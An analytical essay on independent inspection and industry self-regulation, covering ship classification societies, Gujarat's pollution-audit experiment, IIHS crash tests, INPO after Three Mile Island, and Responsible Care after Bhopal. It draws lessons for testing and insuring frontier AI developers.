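About fifty organizations, known as classification societies, now do this work. They write rules for building ships, survey ships in service and issue certificates. A ship cannot operate commercially without a certificate, according to Smeele and Stevens in *Classification societies and the public interest*. Many governments also delegate their own safety inspections to the societies. The best regarded belong to the International Association of Classification Societies (IACS), but Smeele and Stevens call others "of lesser repute".

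A ship's owner normally chooses and pays the classification society that surveys the ship, and can replace it. Suppose a surveyor tells an owner to replace $3 million of corroded steel, and a second society would accept $1 million of repairs. The owner can save $2 million by switching, and the stricter society then loses its fees for the rest of the ship's life (D in the adoption condition). Insurers and companies that hire ships discourage switching to a lenient society by refusing certificates from societies they distrust, but they rarely see the steel itself.

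Britain had this problem with anchor cables. In 1864 Parliament required cable tests that followed Lloyd's Register's specifications, but allowed other testers. The requirement created customers who needed a certificate and had no particular reason to want a strict test, and less scrupulous testers soon appeared. In 1871 the government changed the law and asked Lloyd's Register to do all the testing.

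Two oil spills made the weakness of ship classification a political issue in Europe. In December 1999 the Erika, a 24-year-old tanker, broke in two off Brittany and spilled about 20,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil. The Italian classification society RINA had certified the ship, having taken over from the French Bureau Veritas the year before. In 2008 a Paris court convicted RINA of negligence for renewing the certificate after a rushed inspection, and France's highest court upheld the conviction in 2012. The fine was only €175,000, but RINA also shared liability for about €200 million in damages.

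In November 2002 the 26-year-old tanker Prestige broke up off northwestern Spain and spilled roughly 63,000 tonnes of oil. The American Bureau of Shipping had certified it. Spain sued the society in New York, and in 2012 an appeals court ruled against Spain because it had not shown that the society acted recklessly. Neither disaster proves that an owner sought a lenient surveyor, but both societies belonged to IACS, so the problem was not confined to societies with bad reputations.

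After the Erika sank, IACS tightened its rules on switching between classification societies. A member that takes on an older ship must get the ship's survey history from the previous society, and the owner must complete overdue surveys and repairs before receiving a full certificate. This makes it much harder for an owner to avoid repairs by switching between members, though the owner can still move to a society outside the association.

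The European Union went further. It already decided which classification societies could inspect ships on behalf of its member governments, and a 2001 directive strengthened its power to suspend them. In 2002 it created the European Maritime Safety Agency, which inspects the societies themselves. A 2009 regulation allowed fines of up to 5 percent of a society's turnover and made the recognized societies set up an independent body to assess their quality controls. The EU also brought forward its phase-out of single-hull tankers and in 2003 barred them from carrying heavy fuel oil to or from its ports.

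Shipowners still choose and pay the classification societies that inspect their ships. Large tanker spills have become much rarer since the Prestige sank, but they were already declining, and double hulls spread during the same years. Nobody can confidently say how much of the decline came from better inspection.

### The Gujarat experiment

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat gives much clearer evidence about who should pay the inspector. For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to change how auditors were chosen and paid.

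Starting in 1996, Gujarat required highly polluting plants to submit an environmental audit every year. The plant hired and paid a private auditor, who was supposed to visit three times, sample the air and water, and report to the regulator. Plants paid an average of about $480, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around $800. Many auditors evidently did not take all the measurements. The regulator considered the reports so unreliable that it barely used them.

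The experiment covered all 473 plants that needed this kind of audit in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose 233 for a new system and left 240 under the old one. The new system ran for two years, 2009 and 2010, and made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
- A common fund paid auditors a flat fee of about $900 per audit, enough to cover the work and a small profit. The researchers raised this money, so the plants paid nothing.
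- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20 percent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks of the audit.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat checks. The most accurate half earned $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700.

Near the end of the second year, the researchers also ran repeat checks at plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. Auditors had reported 7 percent of airborne-particle readings at those plants as above the legal limit, but in the repeat checks, 59 percent were. Auditors had reported most plants as just below the limit, where a reading would look legal without looking suspiciously good.

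| Finding | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Particle readings that auditors reported as just under the limit (75 to 100 percent of it) | 73% | 39% |
| Particle readings that repeat checks found in that range | 19% | 14% |
| Readings for all pollutants falsely reported as legal | 29% | About 5% |

The new system therefore cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent, though auditors still reported suspiciously many particle readings just under the limit. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm reported more pollution when the plant was not its client, so better auditors taking the new jobs can't explain the improvement.

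The plants responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary.) Water pollution fell by 0.30 standard deviations, while the fall in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. These are large changes for the dirtiest plants. For one measure of organic waste in water, a standard deviation was 203 milligrams per liter at plants whose waste got no further treatment, and the legal limit was 30.

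Yet the share of readings within the legal limits barely rose. The worst polluters made nearly all the cuts, and many of them stayed above the limit. This happened because an honest audit changed a plant's behavior when the regulator was likely to punish what the audit found. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10 percent of cases where a reading was up to one and a half times the limit, but in more than 70 percent of cases where the reading was over ten times the limit.

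The experiment tested the four changes together, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but that comparison was not randomized. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. If auditors got higher fees without checks, they could keep the money and go on inventing readings. If plants still chose their auditors, auditors known for leniency would win business even with some checks.

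Duflo and colleagues estimate costs of about $1,300 per plant and benefits of $7,300, but warn that these figures are far from definitive. The results also cover only two years. In a permanent system, the colleges might collude with the auditors they check, and someone other than researchers would have to pay. A fee on every plant could finance the common fund without letting any plant choose which auditor gets its money.

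### Crash tests that insurers pay for

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American nonprofit, crashes new cars and publishes ratings of how well they protect people. Car insurers fund it, and they save money when crashes cause fewer injuries. Carmakers do not hire the institute, and they cannot keep a model out of its tests, because it can buy the car from a dealer.

By 2012 nearly every new car earned the top rating in IIHS's older frontal test, in which 40 percent of the car's width hits a barrier. People were still dying in frontal crashes, so IIHS added a harder "small overlap" test, which simulates a car's front corner hitting another vehicle, a tree or a pole. The car travels at 40 miles per hour, and only 25 percent of its width, on the driver's side, hits a rigid barrier. An impact this narrow often misses the main structure that absorbs a frontal impact.

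Claims Journal (2012) reported that only three of the first 11 luxury and near-luxury models tested earned one of the top two ratings, "good" or "acceptable". The Mercedes-Benz C-Class and Audi A4 were among the four rated "poor". An inspector that needed these companies' fees might have hesitated to introduce a test that most of their cars would fail.

By 2016, 13 carmakers had changed the structure of 97 vehicles, and nearly three quarters of these then earned a good rating, according to IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016). No law required the changes. Buyers could see the ratings, so a safer structure brought in revenue (V in the adoption condition) that a carmaker could not have counted on if weak structures had stayed hidden.

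However, some carmakers had strengthened only the side that IIHS tested. In 2016 the institute took seven small SUVs with good ratings on the driver's side and crashed them on the passenger's side. Only the Hyundai Tucson would have earned a good rating. Three others would have been rated acceptable, two marginal and one, the Toyota RAV4, poor. The barrier pushed up to 13 inches farther into the RAV4 on the passenger's side than on the driver's side. Two models had visibly different structures on the left and right, and two more looked symmetrical but also held up much worse on the passenger's side.

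IIHS had encouraged carmakers to fix the driver's side first if that would help them improve more models quickly. But a comparison with the older test suggests that carmakers were also designing for the tests they expected. When IIHS repeated the older test on the passenger's side of two of the SUVs, it found little difference between the sides. Many cars are sold worldwide, and in countries where the driver sits on the right, testers hit the right side. No other organization ran the small-overlap test, so carmakers had less reason to protect both sides in that kind of crash.

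The institute then required cars from the 2018 model year onward to earn a good or acceptable result on the passenger's side to win its highest award, as Jalopnik's *The Toughest Car Crash Test Just Got Even Tougher* reported. By 2023, virtually every vehicle that IIHS tested earned a good rating on both sides. When the driver's-side test began, about 10 percent had earned a good rating and 40 percent a poor one.

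The ratings also seem to predict deaths on the road. IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023) compared frontal crashes from 2012 to 2020 and found that drivers of good-rated vehicles were 12 percent less likely to die than drivers of poor-rated ones. The study adjusted for vehicle type, weight and driver demographics, but carmakers that did well on this test may also have built safer cars in other ways. The institute was also evaluating its own program. However, the data included all frontal crashes, so the benefit in small-overlap crashes is probably larger than 12 percent.

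### Which safeguards made inspectors independent

To keep its surveyors honest, Lloyd's Register after 1834 forbade them to accept any private payment, on pain of instant dismissal, and barred its full-time surveyors from owning a stake in ships they inspected. Lloyd's Register Foundation says the society also moved them regularly from port to port so that they wouldn't become too close to local shipbuilders.

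However, staff records show that most of the surveyors hired in the 1830s spent their whole surveying careers in one port, according to Jones (2023) in *Local knowledge, global change*. Many were already local businessmen. John Brunton, a surveyor at Sunderland, was a shipbuilder there who had nearly gone bankrupt in 1833. At Portsmouth, John Oakshott went on selling coal while working part-time for the Register. Local men were useful because they knew the yards and the ships, but the rotation rule can't have done much to keep this first generation independent.

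Gujarat's old audit system also had strict rules, but they didn't prevent widespread false reporting. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years and could lose them for a false report. An audit team could take on no more than 15 plants a year, and an audit firm could keep a client for at most three years in a row. Making a plant change auditors every three years achieves little if the plant also picks the next one, because every auditor still benefits from a reputation for leniency.

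Lloyd's Register still has shipowners and insurers from outside the organization on the committee that can grant or withdraw a ship's classification. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *History of Lloyd's Register's Classification Committee* calls this unique among classification societies. Including both groups can stop insurers from writing rules at the owners' expense, as the London underwriters did in 1797, but the committee has no seat for people on the coast, who suffer when a tanker breaks up.

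Giving advice can also compromise an inspector. IACS's *Class societies in a nutshell* (2022) describes the societies as advisers to the shipping industry on matters such as the risks of new fuels. Their experience is valuable, but a society that helped design a ship may later have to find fault with its own advice. The start-up AIUC also combines several roles. It developed a standard for AI agents and offers insurance linked to it, although an insurer at least loses money when it approves a dangerous product.

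Two safeguards seem to matter most: taking the choice of inspector away from the inspected firm, and having someone else repeat the measurements. Gujarat's new system did both. Lloyd's Register had a weaker form of the second. From 1840 its committee toured the ports to check surveyors' work, but it usually covered only one small area a year. Research on credit ratings also suggests that who pays matters. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies had more business at stake.

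An inspector funded by insurers can still be unfair. Insurers also paid for the Green Book, and its committee kept the grades secret and favored London shipyards. IIHS, by contrast, publishes its results, so carmakers and buyers can challenge them, and it can change a test when carmakers start designing around it.

A developer that hires its own testers to look for dangerous behavior in an AI model is much like a Gujarat plant under the old system. It can choose testers with a reputation for leniency, and the testers know they may lose the next contract if their report is harsh. Outsiders can buy access to a public chatbot and test it much as IIHS tests a car, but they can't do this with a model the developer uses only internally. For those models, developers could pay into a common fund and let another body assign the testers, provided that they also gave the testers access. If developers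 could choose among competing private verifiers, they could switch between them as shipowners can.

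## Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

After part of a reactor's core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979, American nuclear operators founded a private inspector, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), within months, though no law required them to. Every nuclear station in the country takes part in it. Because INPO is the only inspector of its kind, operators can't switch to a more lenient one, as shipowners can with classification societies.

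### Why the utilities policed one another

Dubin and Rothwell's *Preparing for the Improbable* points out that the accident did less damage to the public than to the plant's owner. Wood's *Nuclear Liability After Three Mile Island* (1981) puts damage claims at only $25 million. But the accident also hurt other utilities, because public opposition grew, regulators imposed new requirements, and the industry's expansion slowed. Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* describes how the companies came to see that a bad operator anywhere could ruin them all. In an extreme case, nearly all of Japan's reactors stayed shut for several years after the 2011 Fukushima accident, regardless of who owned them.

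Shared reputation gives companies a reason to improve the industry's worst plant, but also to hide what happens there. The owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, and the case began to expose poor practices at both companies. Trout reports that they settled abruptly under pressure from other plant owners, who wanted no more bad publicity.

Shared liability had not been enough to make the utilities cooperate. From 1975, federal law required every operator to promise to contribute if an accident at any plant caused very large damages. Trout notes that the operators still built no effective body to police themselves until Three Mile Island. The 1975 rule was easy to ignore because they owed nothing under it until after a disaster.

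The utilities could also afford strict safety standards. Most were regulated monopolies with their own territories, so a company that spent more on safety didn't lose customers to one that spent less (D in the adoption condition was close to zero). The *Discussion Paper on the Establishment of an Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* proposed a staff of about 200 and an annual budget of $11 million, or roughly $160,000 for each of the approximately 70 reactors in operation.

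### Inspections, grades and insurance

The accident at Three Mile Island raised doubts about how utilities chose and trained their operators, according to a National Academies account. INPO's founders therefore gave it responsibilities beyond checking equipment. The discussion paper proposed that INPO write benchmarks for running a plant well, accredit training programs, study incidents at every plant and share the lessons.

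INPO sends a team to each plant to watch people work and compare what they do with its benchmarks. The team includes INPO staff and "peer evaluators" from other utilities, who know the work and can bring good ideas back to their own plants. The founders planned annual visits, but Northwood University's *Free Markets Promoting Nuclear Safety* gives the interval as 18 to 24 months.

The team then presents its findings to the utility's senior executives at an exit meeting. INPO grades the plant from 1 (best) to 5. If the grade is poor, INPO is likely to return early and check the plant's progress between visits.

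INPO does not publish the grades, but it shows them to the other chief executives. Rees describes a closed annual meeting at which INPO's president went through the plants by name, from the best grades to the worst. An executive who might have dismissed a fine as a business expense had to watch as professional rivals, many of them friends, saw the company at the bottom of the list. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) credits the combination of executive involvement and harsh but private review with making INPO work. Privacy probably makes operators franker with inspectors, but it also keeps neighbors from learning that they live near a plant with the worst grade.

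Insurance adds a financial penalty. After the accident, utilities set up a mutual, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), which covers, among other losses, the cost of replacement electricity while a damaged reactor is out of service. A utility must belong to INPO to buy a NEIL policy, and Trout reports that INPO's inspections now affect the premium. If a mutual charged every member the same, careless members would pass part of their costs to careful ones. Dubin and Rothwell studied a similar arrangement, the payments that reactor owners must make after an accident at another owner's plant. They found that payments based on each reactor's risk lead to more safety than equal payments.

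### Sleeping operators at Peach Bottom

The Peach Bottom station in Pennsylvania was a test of whether INPO would act against a member. Philadelphia Electric ran the plant, and its chief executive, Lee Everett, had sat on the industry committee that oversaw the plans for INPO. Much of this history comes from a letter by INPO's president, Zack Pate. Austin (1988), a senior executive at Philadelphia Electric, forwarded the letter to the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

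In December 1984 INPO found that performance at the plant was declining and that managers were reluctant to enforce standards. A year later it gave the plant a 5, and Pate wrote to Everett that standards were "unacceptably low". The company's managers were defensive. Pate wrote again, sent a team to check on progress, and in April 1986 met the two top executives privately. That October INPO raised the grade to 4.

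On March 31, 1987, the NRC ordered the plant to shut down because operators had been sleeping on shift. INPO's inspectors had not discovered this. Philadelphia Electric had hired six engineers from General Electric to make the operators more professional, and they went to the NRC after complaining to the company without success. In later interviews, witnesses described rubber-band fights, video games and a time when everyone in the control room was asleep. Periodic inspections could easily miss sleeping operators, who are unlikely to nap in front of a visiting inspector.

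INPO became much tougher after the shutdown. It gave the plant another 5 in the fall of 1987, and in January 1988 Pate wrote to the company's board. The company had removed the plant manager and various supervisors and operators, but Pate blamed headquarters, where nobody appeared to have been held accountable. Pate wrote that reorganizing the same managers would not be enough and that the company needed to bring in senior people from outside. Pate also asked the company to send the letter to NEIL, the plant's other owners and the NRC.

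Trout, citing Rees, says that INPO got the chief executive and the chief operating officer fired by leaking damaging information to the NRC. "Leaking" is a questionable word, since Pate asked the company to give the NRC the letter containing that information, and the company did. But the executives could not treat the letter as mere advice from a trade body, because the NRC could decide whether the plant reopened.

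INPO therefore did act against a member, but slowly. It had correctly identified bad management more than two years before the shutdown, but its private warnings and bad grades had not fixed the problem. The NRC had also criticized the plant's management in 1986 without closing the plant. INPO's main contribution was to direct the blame at the executives.

### How much INPO improved safety

American reactors ran about 60 percent of the time in the year after Three Mile Island and more than 90 percent in the three years before 2010, according to Claims Journal. The first figure is probably unusually low because the industry was still dealing with the accident. But a plant that breaks down less often tends to be safer and more profitable, so the utilities also had a financial reason to improve.

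*Status Report on Changes in the Probability of a Core Damage Accident* (Taylor 1992) provides more direct evidence. NRC staff estimated how likely each of a set of real incidents had been to damage the reactor's core. In the 1970s, a few very dangerous incidents made up most of the risk. A fire at the Browns Ferry plant, for example, accounted for 93 percent of the total for 1975. The staff found no incidents as dangerous in the 1980s, although less serious ones continued at a fairly constant rate. Unplanned automatic shutdowns also fell, to about 1.6 per reactor in 1990, compared with the industry's 1985 goal of no more than three.

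INPO had tracked these shutdowns, studied their causes and recommended ways to prevent them. But over the same period the NRC required better emergency procedures, more realistic training and changes to equipment. One set of changes made a backup cooling system 5 to 100 times more reliable. Taylor calls NRC oversight a major reason for the improvement, but concludes that the shares of credit due to the NRC, INPO and the utilities "cannot be measured". The NRC was judging its own work, but its caution about the shares is justified, because it and INPO both inspected every plant and there is no group inspected by only one of them to compare.

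Wolak and Taylor, who compare nuclear power with finance, list INPO's close monitoring and strong incentives among the reasons for the nuclear industry's relative success. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, also gives insurers much of the credit for a fall of more than 90 percent in critical safety incidents. Devanney thinks INPO has become a bloated monopoly, controlled by big utilities that have little wish to help new competitors, and that nobody there has a reason to weigh the cost of a precaution against its benefit. This doesn't contradict the safety record, because an industry body can make plants safer and also make it harder for anyone else to build one.

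INPO probably raised safety at many plants above the legal minimum, and the NRC's power probably made INPO's advice hard to refuse. Trout cites Rees and Neil Gunningham, who argue that INPO needs the constant threat of stricter regulation to stay effective.

### What the insurers' prices implied

Insurers had to price nuclear accidents long before they had much experience of them. In 1973, Herbert Denenberg, a former Pennsylvania insurance commissioner, used their prices to work out how likely they thought an accident was, for a licensing hearing on Three Mile Island. According to Wood, insurers charged $1,000 a year per $1 million for the top layer of cover. About 42 percent went on expenses, which left $580 for claims, enough to pay for a total loss about once in 1,700 years of one reactor's operation (1,700 reactor-years).

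The federal government's 1975 Reactor Safety Study was far more optimistic than the insurers. It traced the sequences of failures that could lead to a meltdown and put the chance at one in 20,000 reactor-years. Three Mile Island happened after about 500 reactor-years. Wood calculates that premiums implied one accident of that size in about 1,060 reactor-years, while the government study implied one in 33,000. The insurers were therefore too optimistic by a factor of two and the government by a factor of 66.

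Trout gives a different figure for the insurers, one serious incident in 400 reactor-years, and presents it as evidence that they priced nuclear risk accurately as early as the 1970s. But the figure comes from a 1981 study of that year's premiums, which insurers charged after the accident. Premiums from before the accident are a fairer test of foresight, and they still reflected the risk much more accurately than the government study did.

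It is also unclear how accurate the estimate of one in 400 was. Trout says the NRC's 1992 analysis showed that the insurers were closer to the truth, but Taylor warned that the analysis, though reliable about the trend, was very uncertain about the actual level of risk. American power reactors have since run for more than 4,000 reactor-years without another meltdown, whereas a rate of one in 400 would imply about ten. The plants may have become much safer, or the insurers may have charged too much after a frightening loss.

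Premiums are an imperfect guide to what insurers believe. Wood notes that the insurers worked through pools that could have colluded, and that the pools' manager said no company would tie up its money for less than $1,000 per $1 million of cover. Part of the price may therefore have been unrelated to the chance of an accident. In 1973 the insurers covered only the first $95 million of damage, so their prices are weak evidence of how they judged the risk of a catastrophe.

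### A mutual for AI developers

Trout wants frontier AI developers to insure one another against catastrophes through a nonprofit mutual. Each would pay a premium based on its risk and the scale of its activity, and would help elect the board. The mutual would inspect its members, fund safety research and return any surplus to them. Members could lend the mutual engineers, as nuclear utilities lend theirs to INPO. Trout now works for the AI insurer AIUC, but did the research before joining.

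Trout favors a legal mandate requiring the few most advanced AI developers to carry perhaps $2 billion or more of insurance for named catastrophes. Insurers told Trout that they might offer a few hundred million dollars of coverage for a yearly premium of 6 to 10 percent of the amount covered, but that coverage much beyond $500 million would probably be unavailable. The largest developers already struggle to buy enough insurance for ordinary lawsuits. If the developers didn't form a mutual insurer, the government could make insurers jointly cover them, probably at a higher price.

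The law would also bar captives, which are insurers owned by the one company they insure. Google and Microsoft already have them. A captive's losses are its parent's losses, so buying a policy from one only moves money within the company. A captive gives rivals no say over its parent's precautions, and it is unlikely to restrain a parent that underestimates a danger or is rushing to release a model. If large developers could use captives, smaller ones would also have to find insurance on their own.

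Suppose five developers of equal size form a mutual and share losses equally. If one causes a $2 billion loss, each pays $400 million. Each developer therefore has a financial stake in the other four's precautions, much as the nuclear utilities had a stake in Peach Bottom. But the developer that caused the loss pays only a fifth of it, which creates a serious moral hazard unless careless members pay higher premiums. To set those premiums, the mutual would have to judge accurately which members are careless, which is much harder for AI than for nuclear power.

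One reason is that AI developers compete for the same customers, whereas a utility in Pennsylvania had nothing to gain from keeping a plant in California shut. A few months' delay to one company's model could be worth billions to another. Rivals on the mutual's board might therefore be too strict with a competitor, or they might all agree to go easy on one another. Trout points out that insurers are exempt from much of federal antitrust law, which would let the members cooperate on safety. But the exemption does not cover boycotts, so the mutual could not arbitrarily refuse to admit a developer.

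Secrecy also makes peer inspection harder. A visiting nuclear engineer can copy a better way to maintain pumps without hurting the host, but a visiting AI engineer might learn how the host trains its models. The mutual could use permanent staff who are forbidden to work for a competitor, but it would then lose some of the up-to-date expertise that makes peers useful.

INPO also inspects plants that stay in one place and change slowly. An 18-month-old grade is still informative about a reactor, but an AI developer may replace its models several times in that period. Trout replies that people can deliberately attack an AI system to find its weaknesses, which is much cheaper and safer than attacking a working reactor. That advantage means inspectors could test each new model before release. They would still need access to internal models, and they might miss dangers that appear only after millions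 of people start using a model.

AI companies also share the kind of reputation that motivated the utilities, though it may be weaker. Trout warns of an "AI Three Mile Island" that turns the public against the whole industry. Chernobyl and Fukushima both strengthened opposition to nuclear power in Germany and Switzerland. An American AI mutual would likewise leave its members exposed to accidents at foreign companies that it can't inspect. A nuclear accident also usually wrecks the operator's own reactor, whereas a developer whose model helps a terrorist still has the model.

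*Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) is more hopeful about industry cooperation. It draws four lessons from aviation and four from nuclear power, and argues that voluntary programs can use AI companies' expertise without overburdening them. It applies these lessons to bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers. Trout sees the beginnings of an AI version of INPO in the Forum, but thinks it has a very long way to go. Simpson and colleagues chose two industries in which voluntary programs had already helped to improve safety, so their study shows what cooperation can achieve but not how often it succeeds. They do not cover the chemical industry's Responsible Care program, for instance. Both industries they chose also have strong government regulators, and they address two of their seven recommendations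 to regulators.

The lack of a comparable AI regulator is the biggest obstacle to copying INPO. The NRC licenses reactors, keeps inspectors at the plants and had the power to close Peach Bottom. No American agency has the same powers over frontier developers. A developer that disliked its grade from a purely voluntary mutual could leave and keep releasing models. Under Trout's insurance law, it would first have to find another insurer willing to provide billions of dollars in coverage, and there might not be one.

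## Chemical makers after Bhopal

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Like nuclear operators after Three Mile Island, American chemical makers eventually set up their own safety program. But the program, Responsible Care, began without inspectors, and no regulator enforced it.

The companies had a common reputation to protect. King and Lenox (2000) report in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that favorable opinion of the industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990, and that most of the public did not distinguish one chemical company from another. Nash, in a chapter for the National Academies, observes that trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that people already distrust.

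### What members promised

The Chemical Manufacturers Association, a trade group of about 180 companies, created Responsible Care in October 1989 and made it a condition of membership. Members accepted ten principles and six codes, which contained more than 100 management practices on subjects such as preventing pollution, running plants safely and planning with neighbors for emergencies.

The codes set out procedures for companies to have but didn't limit how much they could pollute. The pollution code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but didn't specify an amount. King and Lenox point out that a company could comply by using less paper in its offices.

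Each company assessed its own progress once a year and its chief executive signed the report, but nobody from outside had to check it. The association told members to "move at the pace that's right for them", as long as they reported some progress.

The association's policy was to expel any company that persistently ignored the code, but in the first decade it expelled no one. Antitrust law limits the penalties that competitors can impose on one another, and the board consisted of executives from the member companies. Because members assessed themselves, the association would also have had little evidence against any of them. It contacted the slowest members and offered help, an approach that one board member called a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Expulsion was a weak threat anyway, because an expelled company could keep making chemicals. It would also still benefit from much of the association's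 lobbying, since laws that favor the industry favor non-members too.

### Whether members polluted less

Federal law has required many American factories to report their toxic releases since 1987. King and Lenox used these reports to follow 3,606 chemical plants, owned by about 1,500 firms, through 1996. Only 130 of the firms belonged to Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but they owned roughly a third of the plants.

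Some chemicals are far more dangerous than others, so King and Lenox weighted the 246 chemicals in their data by toxicity. Each chemical's weight is one divided by the government's threshold for reporting a spill, which is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol. A plant that released 100 pounds of each would score 100 for the arsenic and 0.02 for the alcohol. They then estimated how much a plant of the same size and line of business usually released that year, and measured how far each plant was above or below that amount.

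The firms in Responsible Care in 1990 were larger than other chemical firms, depended more on chemicals and were better known. King and Lenox measured how well known they were by asking business students which companies they recognized. Members also polluted more than other firms with similar plants and tended to work in dirtier branches of the industry.

Members then cleaned up more slowly than non-members. The industry as a whole cut its weighted releases by nearly half over the decade. After 1990 the non-members improved faster than before, while the members improved at the same pace. King and Lenox suggest this may be because the code drew attention to the companies that had not signed it.

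But members may have differed from other firms in ways the data don't show. For example, they may have looked dirtier because they reported their releases more carefully. When King and Lenox compared each firm only with itself, before and after it joined or left, the effect of membership was too small to distinguish from chance. Few firms joined or left, so this test had little chance of detecting an effect. The study gives good reason to doubt that the code sped up its members' progress, but much weaker reason to think it slowed them down.

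Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to separate the effect of membership in Responsible Care from differences between firms that join and firms that don't. They studied 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms between 1988 and 2001, using instrumental variables. This method requires a factor that makes a firm more likely to join but does not directly affect pollution at the plant being studied. Suppose local rules force Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Joining then costs Dow less because it has already done some of the work, and if it joins, its Louisiana plant joins too. The New Jersey rules don't apply in Louisiana, so any change in pollution there that is associated with those rules probably comes from membership. Firms with a single plant have no other plant to use in this way, so for the full sample they used other factors,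 such as whether a firm had belonged to the association before the code existed.

Membership in Responsible Care raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by an estimated 15.9 percent on average, compared with similar plants outside the program. Pollution across all the plants studied was falling by about 4 percent a year, so the increase offset roughly four years of decline.

The method would fail if Dow's engineers took what they learned in New Jersey to Louisiana, but that error would make membership look better than it was. The estimate also seems to depend on the sample and the measure, which is a bigger reason for caution. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, covered 2,735 plants and measured air pollution per employee. Its main result was statistically compatible with anything from a 2 percent fall to a 12 percent rise. The code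 did not produce a sizable reduction in either version.

Responsible Care may have done better on accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, applied a similar method to 2,963 plants over the same years and found that membership made accidents less likely. Self-interest would explain the difference, because an explosion damages the company's own plant, while routine toxic releases mostly harm the neighbors.

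### Adverse selection and free riding

Adverse selection happens when a scheme attracts mainly the riskier firms, because they gain most from joining. A company with a bad record had more reason to fear lawsuits, protests and inspections, so it gained more from a respectable code it could cite after an accident. Outsiders couldn't easily tell a careful member from a careless one, so in the adoption condition a member received V, the value of a better reputation, whether or not it paid C, the cost of cleaning up.

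Suppose membership costs $500,000 a year in dues and paperwork. It saves a dirty company $2 million a year in legal and political trouble, but a clean one only $200,000, so only the dirty company joins. If the association then made every member spend $3 million a year on pollution controls, the dirty company would leave. A voluntary code can therefore lose the firms that most need it as soon as it becomes strict.

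Free riding weakens the code further, because the whole industry often suffers when self-regulation fails (Lenox 2004, *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*). If a cleanup is worth $30 million to an industry of 150 equal companies, the company that pays for it receives only $200,000 of that benefit. A company as large as Du Pont would receive a much larger share. King and Lenox argue that it might gain from improving the industry's reputation even if others did nothing, but smaller members could then leave the work to Du Pont.

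The evidence for free riding is stronger than the evidence for adverse selection in the strict sense. Most members had belonged to the association before it had a code. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in a draft paper, count 126 member firms in 1988 and 142 in 2001, and King and Lenox found no rush of dirty firms into the program after 1990 and no flight of clean ones. The polluters in the program seem to have been members already, rather than firms the code attracted, and the code did little to make them change.

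The results still depend on accounting for which firms belonged. In the draft's simple comparison, members' plants emitted about 20 percent more air pollution per employee than other plants. After adjusting for the kind of firm that belonged, the gap was 3 to 5 percent, too small to distinguish from zero.

### What outside certification changed

The association added a voluntary peer review in 1996. *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013) reports that the reviewers checked whether a company had suitable management systems, but not how much pollution it released or whether it broke the law.

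By 2002 the industry argued that its critics were describing an old program. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), Yosie, speaking for the association, said it had replaced the earlier codes with a modern management system and added a security program with outside verification. Yosie also cited the recognition Responsible Care had received at that year's World Summit in Johannesburg. Neither point contradicts what King and Lenox found about the 1990s. Lenox agreed that the industry as a whole was getting cleaner, but mainly credited public pressure and more efficient production.

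The association had another reason to change the program. Laws and regulations covered 13 percent of Responsible Care's original activities in 1988 and 75 percent in 2002, so members could do most of what the code required just by obeying the law.

From 2005 every member needed a certificate from an independent, accredited auditor. The auditors had to visit headquarters and plants by the end of 2007, and companies had to renew the certificate every three years. Auditors confirmed that a company had a system for setting environmental goals and working toward them, but the certificate did not require any particular level of emissions.

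*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) provides the best evidence on the switch to compulsory certification. It followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and compared members with non-members before and after the switch. It found no statistically discernible average effect on emissions, and the result held up under several sets of assumptions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) found no statistically significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants. The two studies would probably have detected a large improvement, though they could have missed a small one.

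Certification may have failed because Responsible Care auditors checked that a company had a procedure for reducing pollution, which the company could follow without reducing pollution much. In the Gujarat experiment, by contrast, auditors measured chimney emissions, and the regulator could close the worst plants.

King is more positive about the reforms. In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, from the Tuck School of Business, King cites a federal report that credits King and Lenox's research with helping to improve the program. King also writes that successful programs discipline members through pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation, and that many use outside checks. Responsible Care added outside checks, but a member whose emissions stayed high had little to fear from the association as long as it kept its certificate.

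### The Frontier Model Forum

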